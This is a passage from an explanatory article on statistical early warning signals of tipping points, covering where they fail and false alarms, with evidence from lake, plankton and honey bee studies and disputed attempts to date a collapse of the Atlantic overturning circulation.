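In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues counted 65 indicators in studies of real data, and 44 of those indicators appeared only once. With so many indicators, and a choice of window and smoothing method for each, someone who already knows that a system collapsed has a good chance of finding one that rose before the collapse.

### Disturbing the system on purpose

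All these statistics estimate the recovery rate from whatever disturbances happen to occur. An experimenter can measure it more directly by moving the system a known distance and timing its return. When λ is 1, half the disturbance is gone after 0.69 time units, and when λ is 0.1, that takes 6.9. This calculation doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, so rougher weather can't be mistaken for a loss of stability, though it makes the return harder to measure.

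Scheffer and colleagues point out that the push can be very small, because the relevant measure is the speed of recovery close to the resting state. In a system spread over a large area, disturbing one small part may be enough. Recovery time was also the most reliable indicator when Dakos compared several in three models of land turning to desert, and the only one that came close to working everywhere.

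The push has to be large enough to stand out from the background. In the fold model with α = 0.25 and σ = 0.3, ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the ridge is 1.0 away from the resting point. A single push of 0.1 would disappear in the noise, whereas a push of 0.8 towards the ridge could send the system over it. An experimenter could average the results of a hundred pushes of 0.1 if the system recovered fully after each one and did not weaken much during the experiment. This is feasible with a tank of plankton but not with the Atlantic currents, so people who study large systems have to wait for a drought or a storm. Even then, they often don't know exactly how big the disturbance was or what state the system was returning to.

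### Breaks without a signal

*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual method: the system rests at a fixed state, its slowing is visible in the measured quantity, and the state ends through a loss of stability rather than a run of shocks. If any of these is wrong, the system may break without a detectable rise in the indicators.

Noise-induced tipping is the plainest case. If α stays fixed, so does λ, and there is no reason to expect the indicators to rise before the kicks that carry the system over the ridge. A warning can still seem to appear in hindsight, because a record that ends in an escape is likely to end with an unusual series of kicks in one direction, which looks like larger and longer-lasting fluctuations. Anyone who collects only records of collapses will therefore find too many signals, even among systems that never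 weakened.

Slower recovery can sometimes warn of rate-induced tipping too. In the sliding-valley example, when the valley moves at speed c, the ball's effective margin is α − c, so it recovers from disturbances at the rate 2√(α − c). With α = 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.25 lowers the recovery rate from 1.41 to 1.00. The usual indicators should therefore rise if c increases gradually, but if c jumps, there may be no time to collect a window of data. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) proposes indicators meant to cover both gradual weakening and excessive speed.

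The method can fail even at an ordinary fold if conditions change too fast. Clarke and colleagues measure this speed as the system's response time divided by the time over which conditions change. When this ratio is below about 0.1, the variance and autocorrelation of a simulated time series distinguish systems approaching the fold from controls, provided the analyst chooses the window well. With a badly chosen window, the ratio may have to be below 0.01. Above 0.1, the AUC drops towards 0.5, which is chance level, because the system is no longer close to its resting state and the window contains too few independent fluctuations.

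These limits are a problem for climate scientists. Assuming conditions change over 50 years, Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate the ratio at 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic currents, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Spatial indicators still have some skill when the ratio is near 1, but only if different places fluctuate more or less independently, which may be true of a forest but is less likely for an ocean current that moves as a whole. In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, neither kind of indicator works when places fluctuate together and change is rapid.

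The signal can also be present in the system but nearly absent from the data. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) considers a system with many variables that is losing stability in only one direction. An instrument usually records a mixture of that direction and others whose stability isn't changing. The variance of the mixture still becomes infinite at the fold, but fluctuations from the other directions can hide the increase until the system is very close to it.

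Suppose an alarm sounds when the variance is 50 percent above its starting value. By their formula, if the instrument records only the weakening direction, the alarm sounds with four ninths of the margin left. If nine tenths of the starting variance comes from other directions, the variance in the weakening direction has to grow sixfold before the total rises by half, and the alarm sounds with only one thirty-sixth of the margin left. An analyst who assumes the instrument records only the weakening direction will then think the system is safer than it is.

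Choosing the slowest-recovering direction doesn't always solve this. Ashwin and colleagues simulate a system with two directions, one of which keeps a recovery rate of about 2.8 throughout. The direction that will eventually fail starts out recovering faster than that, and becomes the slower of the two only shortly before the tipping point. Until then, an analyst who follows the slowest recovery is watching the wrong direction. In another of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's examples, a system with momentum, the variance of position grows without limit as the fold approaches but the variance of velocity stays constant, so a record of velocities would miss the growth.

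Seasonal systems have no fixed resting state to return to. In *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026) simulate a seasonal system that jumps between two states in every cycle, and try to predict when the jumping will stop. Measuring how much of a disturbance survives from one cycle to the next is nearly useless, because almost none of it survives a slow cycle, even when the jumping is about to stop. Variance and autocorrelation within each cycle are better predictors. The best predictor is the timing of the jump, which comes later in the cycle as the seasonal forcing weakens.

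In a cascade, recovery may slow in the upstream system but not in the downstream system it tips. Ashwin and colleagues connect a slow upstream system to a downstream one that reacts twenty times faster. In one version, the upstream system pushes the downstream one only while the upstream system is partway through its own transition. Until then, nothing weakens the downstream system, so its recovery rate doesn't fall. Once the upstream transition begins, the push quickly exceeds what the downstream system can withstand, and the downstream system tips before the upstream transition has finished. Monitoring the upstream system could give warning during its long period of gradual weakening, but monitoring only the downstream system would give warning for at most the duration of the upstream transition.

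Early warning is more likely to work when the upstream transition only moves the second system closer to its threshold. According to Dakos and colleagues, the second system's indicators may then jump to a higher level well before it tips.

### Signals without a break

The variance, σ²/(2λ), can give false alarms because it also depends on the noise. If the noise doubles in strength, the variance quadruples, although the system is as stable as before. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, so analysts usually want to see both rise. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) estimate the restoring pull and the noise separately. In their simulations this helps show whether noise is driving a transition, but the estimates become very uncertain near the transition, when they are most needed.

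Requiring both indicators to rise doesn't help if the disturbances themselves become longer-lasting. The fold model assumes that each kick is independent of the one before, but real disturbances such as droughts and heatwaves persist. Let β be the rate at which a typical disturbance fades. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the variance and autocorrelation for a system with recovery rate λ under such disturbances:

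variance = σ²/(2λβ(λ + β))

autocorrelation = (λe^(−βΔt) − βe^(−λΔt))/(λ − β)

Swapping λ and β leaves both formulas unchanged. If λ stays at 1 while β falls from 2 to 0.5, with Δt = 1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the variance rises eightfold. Both would change by the same amounts if β stayed at 1 and λ, the system's recovery rate, fell from 2 to 0.5. An observer with only these two indicators therefore can't tell a weakening system from a healthy one in a slower environment. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) makes the same point about purely linear systems, which have no fold to approach but can still produce both signals when correlated noise changes over time.

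Computing the same indicators for the disturbances is a sensible check. If rainfall has become more autocorrelated, a similar change in the vegetation may just reflect the rain. But this check works only if the system doesn't affect the disturbances. The Amazon rainforest recycles much of its own moisture, as Dakos and colleagues note, so a change in rainfall there could result from the forest's decline.

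Better instruments can cause false alarms too. Random measurement error makes successive readings less alike. If the error has the same variance as the system itself, a true autocorrelation of 0.37 appears as 0.18. Switching to an instrument with one-tenth the error variance raises the measured value to 0.33, even though the system hasn't changed. This is a practical concern for long satellite records, which often combine data from several generations of sensors. Fortunately, the better instrument also lowers the total variance, by 45 percent in this example, whereas a system that is truly slowing down should show a rise in both variance and autocorrelation.

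Sometimes the slowing is real but no sudden break follows. One example is a population that obeys dx/dt = rx − x², where r is the growth rate when numbers are low. The population settles at x = r and recovers from small disturbances at rate r. As conditions worsen and r falls to zero, it recovers more and more slowly, just as it would before a fold, but it declines smoothly to zero. If conditions improve while a few individuals are left, it grows back the same way. The worked example of slowing down in the review by Scheffer and colleagues is also of this milder type, in which the stable and unstable states exchange stability when they meet instead of vanishing.

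In principle, an analyst could tell the two cases apart by how the recovery rate declines. When half the margin is gone, the rate has fallen by half in the population model but by only 29 percent in the fold model. If autocorrelation started at 0.37 in both, it would now be 0.61 in the population model and 0.49 in the fold model. A hundred measurements would rarely be enough to separate those values, and the analyst would also have to know how much of the margin was gone.

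A system can also approach a real fold and then turn back, as in a simulation by Ashwin and colleagues. Recovery slows as the slow variable nears the threshold, and the method correctly detects the slowing. But the slow variable then retreats, so extrapolating the trend predicts a tipping that never happens. This counts as a false alarm under the usual scoring, even though the system did come close to its tipping point.

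## Ecology: what experiments and field records show

In a simulation it is easy to tell whether an alarm was false, because the programmer knows where the threshold is. Field ecologists rarely know where a lake's threshold lies, or whether it has one. Some have therefore built small living systems with a known threshold and pushed them past it.

### Water fleas, cyanobacteria and yeast

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually reduced the food supply of some laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and kept it constant for others. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching transition as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, ahead. Two indices that combined several indicators did better. The comparison with the well-fed populations was very important because the populations were already fluctuating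 for other reasons before the food began to decline, so the underfed populations alone would not have provided a reliable baseline.

The ecologist Annelies Veraart and her colleagues measured recovery directly in cyanobacteria, which need light for photosynthesis but are harmed when it is very strong. A dense culture shades itself, but if the light gets too strong, the culture thins, the remaining cells get even more light, and the population collapses. The team raised the light in steps, gave the culture small setbacks and timed its regrowth. Recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels leading up to the critical one. The autocorrelation of the culture's small natural fluctuations also rose, so in this case the indirect statistic tracked the recovery rate it is meant to stand for, which few field studies can check.

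Dai (2012) studied budding yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells break down sugar outside their walls and share the product, so a dense population can thrive where a sparse one starves. Dai used replicate populations to map the tipping point experimentally. Near that point, fluctuations in population density were larger and lasted longer, and the populations were more vulnerable to disturbance.

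These experiments show that critical slowing down happens in living things and that the usual statistics can detect it. But the conditions were favourable, because each experiment used a single species in a container, and the experimenters controlled the stress and knew that a collapse was coming. We also learn more from them about how near a population is to collapse than about when it will collapse, since the experimenters set how fast the stress increased.

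### Adding bass to a lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tried the same thing on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, their predator. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009. They expected the bass to breed and eat the small fish, which would let the larger zooplankton flourish and cause the algae they graze on to begin fluctuating. They used a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated as the reference.

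The bass bred, and by late August 2009 Peter Lake held almost 1,300 young bass. Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. For much of July 2009, the lake's estimated recovery rate was close to zero and autocorrelation was near 1. Variance was high for most of the 2009 season. By about 18 August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warning came more than a year before the transition was complete.

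That is a long lead time, but the researchers measured it to the end of the transition, and they acknowledge that the signals appeared while the change was under way. If they had measured it to the onset, the lead time might have been much shorter, or zero.

The reference lake makes it unlikely that weather caused the signals. But the experiment compared only one treated lake with one untreated lake, and Carpenter and colleagues say they designed it to make detection as likely as possible, by driving the change slowly and sampling often. They did not test whether anyone could have used the warning to reverse the shift. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

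### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers can't deliberately collapse large numbers of lakes, so many studies look back at systems that have already collapsed and check whether the indicators rose beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, explain why this can make an indicator look better than it is.

The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from the courtroom. In *People v. Collins*, which reached California's Supreme Court in 1968, a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The lower court convicted, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Several people among millions may match, so a small chance that an innocent person matches is not the same as a small chance that a matching person is innocent.

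For early warnings, the two quantities are the probability of a signal given a collapse and the probability of a collapse given a signal. Studies of past collapses estimate the first, but a lake manager needs the second. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(collapse | signal) = P(signal | collapse) · P(collapse) / P(signal)

The probability that a system showing a signal will collapse can be small, even when nearly every past collapse had a signal, if collapses are rare or healthy systems often give the same signal.

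Boettiger and Hastings found that warning indicators can also rise before a collapse that happens by chance. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, under constant conditions, so it was never approaching a tipping point. In 266 runs, it collapsed by chance. They cut each of these records off just before the collapse and calculated Kendall's τ for the variance and autocorrelation. Many of the values were significantly higher than in otherwise identical runs that survived, because the series of random events that caused each collapse had also raised the indicators.

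Boettiger and Hastings point out that at the moment of the warning, these populations were still being pulled strongly back to their usual size and would probably have recovered, so their later collapse does not show that the signal was right. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), shows that large departures from the usual size that end in recovery can be just as misleading.

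Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold gave no false signals in the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that this method is immune to the bias. Replicated experiments avoid the bias because they count every population, whether or not it collapses. The water flea and yeast experiments therefore deserve more weight than a long list of historical successes, such as the 22 positive results and one negative that Global Tipping Points (2023) counts among 33 studies of climate data.

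### Long records from lakes

Lakes should be a good place to use early warnings, because ecologists have sampled some for decades and understand fairly well why they change. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five lakes in Europe and the United States with well-documented sudden shifts. They took 16 records of plankton, water clarity and similar quantities up to each shift and calculated trends in autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

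At least one indicator moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records, which is about what chance would produce. Autocorrelation and the balance of slow to fast fluctuations moved together in every record, so the four indicators gave in effect three separate chances for at least one to move as expected. Three coin tosses give at least one head seven times in eight, or 14 times in 16. Autocorrelation and standard deviation both rose in five records, against four expected by chance. Of the 64 trends, 28 went the wrong way, and only three were significant in more than half of the comparisons with artificial data. None of the four indicators moved as expected before the largest jump, which was in cyanobacteria in Lake Washington.

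Gsell and colleagues also shortened the records year by year to see how early a warning could have been detected. Some trends were in the expected direction more than ten years before the shift. But in 17 cases the trend was still in that direction when only three years of data were left, so it was impossible to identify when the warning began. A signal present from the start of the record is of little use for predicting when the shift will happen.

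The study had no control lakes, so it couldn't measure a real false-alarm rate. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) included controls. It used plankton records from nine lakes, 44 that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. A shift counted as a critical transition only if the plankton jumped over time, jumped again when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and clustered around two levels. Only four of 18 cases qualified, counting each lake's phytoplankton and zooplankton separately. Other abrupt shifts may have had causes that produce no slowing down, which could explain some of the earlier failures.

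Even with the records sorted this way, most methods did about as well as guessing. The best method combined several plankton groups and added new data to an expanding window. It correctly classified 59 percent of monthly records and 71 percent of yearly ones, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50 percent. These were the results even after O'Brien and colleagues chose the smoothing methods that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

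The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for two of their methods. EWSNet is a neural network for predicting transitions. One version was trained on rescaled data and another on unscaled data. The other method, eigenMAF, tracks the most strongly autocorrelated combination of several plankton groups and had the best overall record of any single indicator.

| Method | Data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
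|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

Changing how the training data were scaled made EWSNet seldom give a warning, whereas before it nearly always gave one. Neither version separates the two kinds of lake well.

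The yearly eigenMAF figures look better. At those rates, if a manager tested 100 lakes, 10 of which were heading for a critical transition, the alarm would sound at 7 of those 10 and at about 43 of the other 90. A lake with an alarm would then have a 14 percent chance of being one of the ten, compared with 10 percent before the test and 6 percent for a lake without an alarm. The test gives some information, but not enough to justify an expensive rescue.

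The test was harsh in that O'Brien and colleagues applied the single-record indicators to every kind of plankton they had data on, though theory suggests that only some kinds will show the slowing. A specialist who knew which kinds to watch might do better, but most managers don't have a good enough model of their lake to identify them.

### Honey bees and three tests

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, published in November 2026, divides the problem into three tests. The first is dynamical plausibility, which means the system must be able to undergo a transition that slowing down should precede. The second is detectability, which means the slowing must be visible in data that people can collect. The third is predictive utility, which means the signal must be specific enough and early enough for people to identify which systems will collapse.

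Three models of a honey bee colony suggest that slowing recovery is a plausible warning sign of collapse. In each model, the death rate of foraging bees slowly rises, and the colony recovers more slowly as that rate approaches a critical value, at which the healthy colony shrinks to nothing. The population declines smoothly to zero, which is a milder transition than a fold.

Warning signs were hard to detect even in simulation. The researchers simulated a colony at ten death rates and looked for a trend in variance and autocorrelation across them. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. To find one, they needed about 1,600 days of data, more than four years, at each rate. Colonies infested with the *Varroa* mite can collapse within one or two years. The simulations also left out the seasons.

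To test how well collapse could be predicted, the researchers used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature might reveal a colony's condition without anyone opening the hive. Five hives were infested with *Varroa* mites, and beekeepers treated the other five against them. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both the hives that collapsed, as theory predicts, and the healthy ones.

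| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was the plain mean, which does not measure slowing down. Ten hives are too few to show that beekeepers could rely on temperature alone. If each hive had one score, a worthless indicator would get an AUC below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a third of the time, and none of the values in the table is clearly different from chance. All the infested hives stood in one apiary and all the treated ones in another, 4 kilometres away, so some differences could come from the site.

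The alarm dates are more discouraging than the AUCs. For mean temperature, the researchers picked the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms, then recorded when each hive first stayed beyond it for five days. With daily data, the alarm missed two of the four colonies that collapsed and sounded in all six that survived. With 20-minute data, it sounded in all ten hives, at a median date of 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the treated ones. The lead times are uncertain because nobody knows exactly when the colonies died.

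One problem is that temperature is a poor measure of the number of bees. In some hives it stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank. Its fluctuations were also strongly correlated over time from the start, which left less room for that correlation to rise. So the study is good evidence against relying on hive temperature, but weaker evidence against early warnings for bees in general.

### Ranking systems by fragility

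Marten Scheffer, who led the field's founding synthesis, accepted part of this criticism early. "A shift can never be predicted because it also involves a coincidental effect," he told Resource (2017), Wageningen University's magazine, after the study by Gsell and colleagues came out. He said researchers could still measure whether a system was losing vitality, and that his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, likewise hold that the signals can show that a system is approaching instability, but not precisely when it will become unstable.

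This predicts only how near a system is to breaking, not when it will break. A ranking of lakes from sturdy to fragile would still be useful to someone who can afford to restore only a few of them, and there is some evidence that lakes can be ranked this way. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* reports on six lake-years (a lake-year is one lake followed for one year), five of which had blooms. The indicators correctly ranked the lakes by resilience, and warnings came 1 to 61 days before a bloom. Because only one lake-year was free of blooms, the false-alarm rate is unknown.

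The indicators' AUC for the hives was close to 0.5, which means they ranked the hives by risk about as well as chance would. Defenders of the indicators therefore need better measurements, even if they claim only that the indicators can rank risk.

Ecologists could measure recovery with a controlled disturbance, by clearing the plants from a small plot in each of several similar landscapes and comparing how fast they grow back. In computer models, this local regrowth slows as the whole landscape approaches collapse. Comparing sites at the same time of year would also avoid a problem with the bees, whose colonies all become more fragile as winter approaches.

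Another way is to measure individuals as well as count them. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, slowly poisoned populations of the single-celled organism *Paramecium caudatum* while an automated system tracked their movement and shape. Changes in behaviour (including slower swimming), body form and abundance appeared in a predictable order. If wild populations follow a similar order, ecologists could use the changes seen so far to judge how far a decline has gone. To predict the date of a collapse, they would also need to know how long each stage lasts, which in the experiment depended on how quickly the researchers added the poison.

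## From a rising indicator to a date: the attempt to predict tipping times

A rising indicator shows at most that a system is getting weaker. To predict a date, a forecaster has to assume a model linking the indicator to the remaining margin and a future path for the slow variable. The forecaster then fits both to the record and solves for the time when the recovery rate reaches zero. Most of the dispute is about these assumptions, since the arithmetic is easy.

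### How the calculation works

In the fold model the recovery rate is λ = 2√α, where α is the margin, so λ² = 4α. If the margin shrinks at a steady speed, λ² falls along a straight line, and the tipping point is where the line reaches zero. (The inverse-velocity plot for the Brumadinho dam works in a similar way.) Since λ = −ln(ρ)/Δt, the margin can also be written in terms of the autocorrelation ρ:

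α = (ln ρ / 2Δt)²

Suppose the autocorrelation of weekly measurements is 0.37 at first and 0.49 fifty years later. Then λ has fallen from 1 to 0.71 per week, and λ² from 1 to 0.5. Half the margin was lost in fifty years, so the other half should last another fifty.

But if the system is like the dwindling population described earlier, whose recovery rate is proportional to the margin itself, then only 29 percent of the margin has gone, and the rest will last another 121 years. Both models fit the two readings perfectly, so the forecaster can't tell from the readings which date to believe.

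Sampling error also makes the predicted date uncertain. Even if the fold model is right, the first reading is exact, and the second comes from 1,000 weekly measurements, the 95 percent range for the time remaining is 29 to 105 years.

The fold model also describes only what happens near the threshold. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, shows how predictions go wrong when it is applied further away. In a standard model with two valleys, λ² falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so a line through the early data always reaches zero too soon. At the starting point of Lohmann's example, the line would put the tipping about 16 percent too early. In a simple model of sea ice, the curve bends the other way, so the predicted date is always too late.

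### Three ways to fit the record

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) compares three fitting methods. One calculates the autocorrelation in a moving window, converts it to a margin with the formula above, and extends the trend. This method assumes that the shocks are independent.

Another method is to estimate the recovery rate by regression, measuring how strongly each change in the system depends on its current state. The version they use allows shocks to persist, and to become more persistent over time. The analyst then converts the result to a margin and extends it as before.

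Maximum-likelihood fitting uses the whole record directly, without the indicators. It searches for the starting margin, speed of weakening and noise strength that make the record most probable under the fold model. If the model is right, this method uses the data more efficiently than the other two.

Ben-Yami and colleagues first tried all three methods on simulated systems that were heading for a fold. They generated 10,000 records from the fold model itself, with independent shocks and a steadily shrinking margin. Each record stopped at time 2,000, and the threshold was at time 3,000. Maximum likelihood did best. The other two methods tended to give dates that were too early and varied widely, mostly because taking a logarithm and squaring it magnifies small errors. When the shocks became more persistent over time, maximum likelihood was also biased towards early dates.

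### A mid-century date for the Atlantic

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a real tipping point concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would cool north-western Europe and shift the tropical rain belts. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, and that record is much too short to calculate a tipping date.

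Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used the sea surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, or "fingerprint". They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. They assumed that the circulation was steady until some year and that its margin then shrank at a constant rate. The best fit put the start of the decline in 1924.

They estimated the date in two ways. First, they calculated the variance and autocorrelation in 55-year windows, converted them to a margin and extended the margin's trend line, which reached zero in 2057. Second, they used maximum likelihood, which gave 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and re-estimated the date from each. This gave a 95 percent interval of 2037 to 2109.

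The interval has differed between versions. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in their April 2023 preprint, but Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, quote the interval as 2025 to 2095.

An interval made this way shows how much the date could vary by chance if the model is right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger. One of their own checks suggests how much larger. To remove background warming, they preferred to subtract the global average twice because this best matched more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. When they subtracted it only once, the estimated collapse moved 58 years later, to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288.

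Their date is the year when the margin runs out, but random shocks could tip the circulation sooner. With the fitted values, the average wait for such a shock drops to 50 years in about 2037. A 50-year window isn't long enough to reliably detect the rise in variance until about 1998. So even if the model is entirely correct, the useful warning period lasts only about four decades.

### A date for a system that cannot tip

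Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the three methods to a system with no tipping point, only a single valley that never changes shape. They drove it with increasingly persistent shocks and added a declining average, which can happen in nature for many reasons. The correct tipping time for this system is infinite.

Maximum likelihood returned a finite date every time. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of the cases, and extrapolating the recovery rate gave one in about half. The estimated recovery rate had no real trend, so it drifted down by chance half the time, but a significance test on the trend would have ruled out most of those dates.

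Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did check, before fitting a date, that the variance and autocorrelation had risen significantly above their early values. But more persistent shocks raise both even in a stable system, so this check would not reliably have caught the problem.

A model can also fit the data well and still give the wrong date. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tested their model's fit by comparing the leftover errors with the distribution the model implies, and found close agreement. Ben-Yami and colleagues fitted the same model to simulated data from a different, two-variable model of the AMOC. The agreement looked about as good, but the predicted tipping dates were too early.

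### From the 2000s to infinity

The choice of data made an even bigger difference. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood method to the same fingerprint, calculated from other records of sea surface temperature. The estimated collapse moved from some time in the 2000s with HadISST, the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used, to some time in the 3000s with ERSSTv5. When they tried other fingerprints, the estimates extended beyond the year 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent its uncertainty. The dates estimated from these versions spread over thousands of years, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter were infinite.

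The datasets disagree because nobody measured most of the ocean in the nineteenth century, and each team fills the gaps differently. HadISST's method damps the fluctuations where data are scarce. As ships, and later satellites, supplied more measurements, the damping weakened and the variance rose, regardless of any change in the ocean itself. HadISST is the only one of the datasets in which the variance rises over the whole period. Gap-filling methods are usually designed to get the average right, which is reasonable for most purposes, but this prediction relies on the variance.

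The assumed path is doubtful too. A steadily shrinking margin might be plausible if the warming effect of carbon dioxide keeps growing linearly, as it roughly has since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that only the most extreme of the standard emission scenarios continues that trend. Air pollution probably also slowed the weakening of the AMOC in recent decades, so the past path may not have been linear either. Better temperature measurements can't settle the future path, since emissions depend on decisions that people have not yet made.

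Ben-Yami and colleagues still see a use for early warning signals, because they argue that detecting a loss of stability is much more robust than dating a collapse. To detect it, an analyst can use autocorrelation or the recovery rate, leave out variance, which is unreliable, compare several fingerprints, and carry the uncertainty in the data through to the result. Three of the four researchers had done this for the AMOC in earlier work and still found a significant decline in the recovery rate. But the same uncertainty in the data gives tipping dates from 2050 to infinity.

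This defence is convincing, but it supports only the modest claim that the AMOC is less stable than before. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple AMOC model twice, with a strong and a weak version of the feedback that can make it collapse. The circulation tipped with the strong feedback and declined smoothly and reversibly with the weak one. Autocorrelation, variance and the corrected recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both runs. So the AMOC may well have lost stability without having a tipping point ahead of it.

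### Later estimates for the Atlantic

Smolders and colleagues tried to improve the method by looking for the best place in the ocean to measure. They used a detailed climate model in which the AMOC collapses around model year 1758, as fresh water slowly enters the North Atlantic. Salinity at the southern edge of the Atlantic, at 34°S, worked best. With salinity data up to model year 1670, extrapolating the recovery rate to zero gave a median collapse date of 1787, 29 years late. Temperature along the same line gave 1959, and measurements further north gave no consistent date.

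Smolders and colleagues then applied the approach to reconstructions of the real ocean and got a mean tipping date of 2050, with an 80 percent range of 2037 to 2064. That 27-year range is hard to believe, because it came from only 65 years of patchy data. The equivalent range in the climate model was almost 400 years wide, from 1688 to 2082, even though the model provided centuries of complete data and the measuring sites were chosen with its help. They say that the uncertainty is difficult to determine and that the method can give only a lower bound on the date.

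Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) also estimated a tipping time near mid-century, between 2040 and 2065, using machine learning in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*. The agreement between estimates may not be reassuring, because Smolders and colleagues suspect that their own estimate matches Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's by coincidence. In Smolders and colleagues' climate model, the subpolar temperatures that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen relied on show no early warning sign of the collapse.

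In Lohmann's model of the AMOC, the estimated date of collapse also depends heavily on which variable is measured. The model has two regions where water sinks, and these can fail one at a time or together. The best estimates come from the sum of temperature and salinity, suitably scaled, in the more vulnerable region. They are too early at first and improve as the collapse approaches. The strength of the overturning, the obvious variable to measure, gives dates that are substantially too late when both regions fail together. The usual indicators also don't show whether the coming collapse will be partial or complete.

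Climate models have made an AMOC collapse look more plausible but no easier to date. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that in simulations extended to 2300, the deep circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions and in at least one model under each of the other scenarios. They ask whether these models are too unstable, whereas the usual worry is that models are too stable. Direct measurements from 2005 to 2023 show no significant downward trend, and some models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases.

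In those simulations, the collapse happens in stages. The deep mixing of surface water in the far north stops first, over 20 to 30 years. The deep circulation then fades as its supply of dense water runs out, and may take 50 to 100 years to shut down. A forecast of "the collapse" could be decades off just because it doesn't specify which stage it refers to.

Some researchers look instead for physical events that come at a known stage of the decline. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes tracking the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reaches a minimum shortly before the collapse in their climate model. The real circulation appears to be heading toward this minimum, but Smolders and colleagues could not get a date from this measure. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes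 are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a more distinctive event in a detailed ocean simulation, where the Gulf Stream jumps 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapses. Satellites show that the real current has drifted north since 1993. A jump like the simulated one would be a much better guide to timing than a slow rise in autocorrelation, but the finding rests on one simulation, and nobody knows whether the interval would be the same in the real ocean.

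A single date is also nearly impossible to score. Unless the AMOC collapses first, no one can check the 2037–2109 interval until 2109. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, argue that forecasters should instead predict whether a system will cross its threshold within a fixed period. Researchers could score such forecasts on many simulated systems, counting missed events and false alarms. The forecasts would still depend on the assumption about the future path, but errors in it matter less over ten years than over a century.

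### TIPMOC: testing for a curve before naming a threshold

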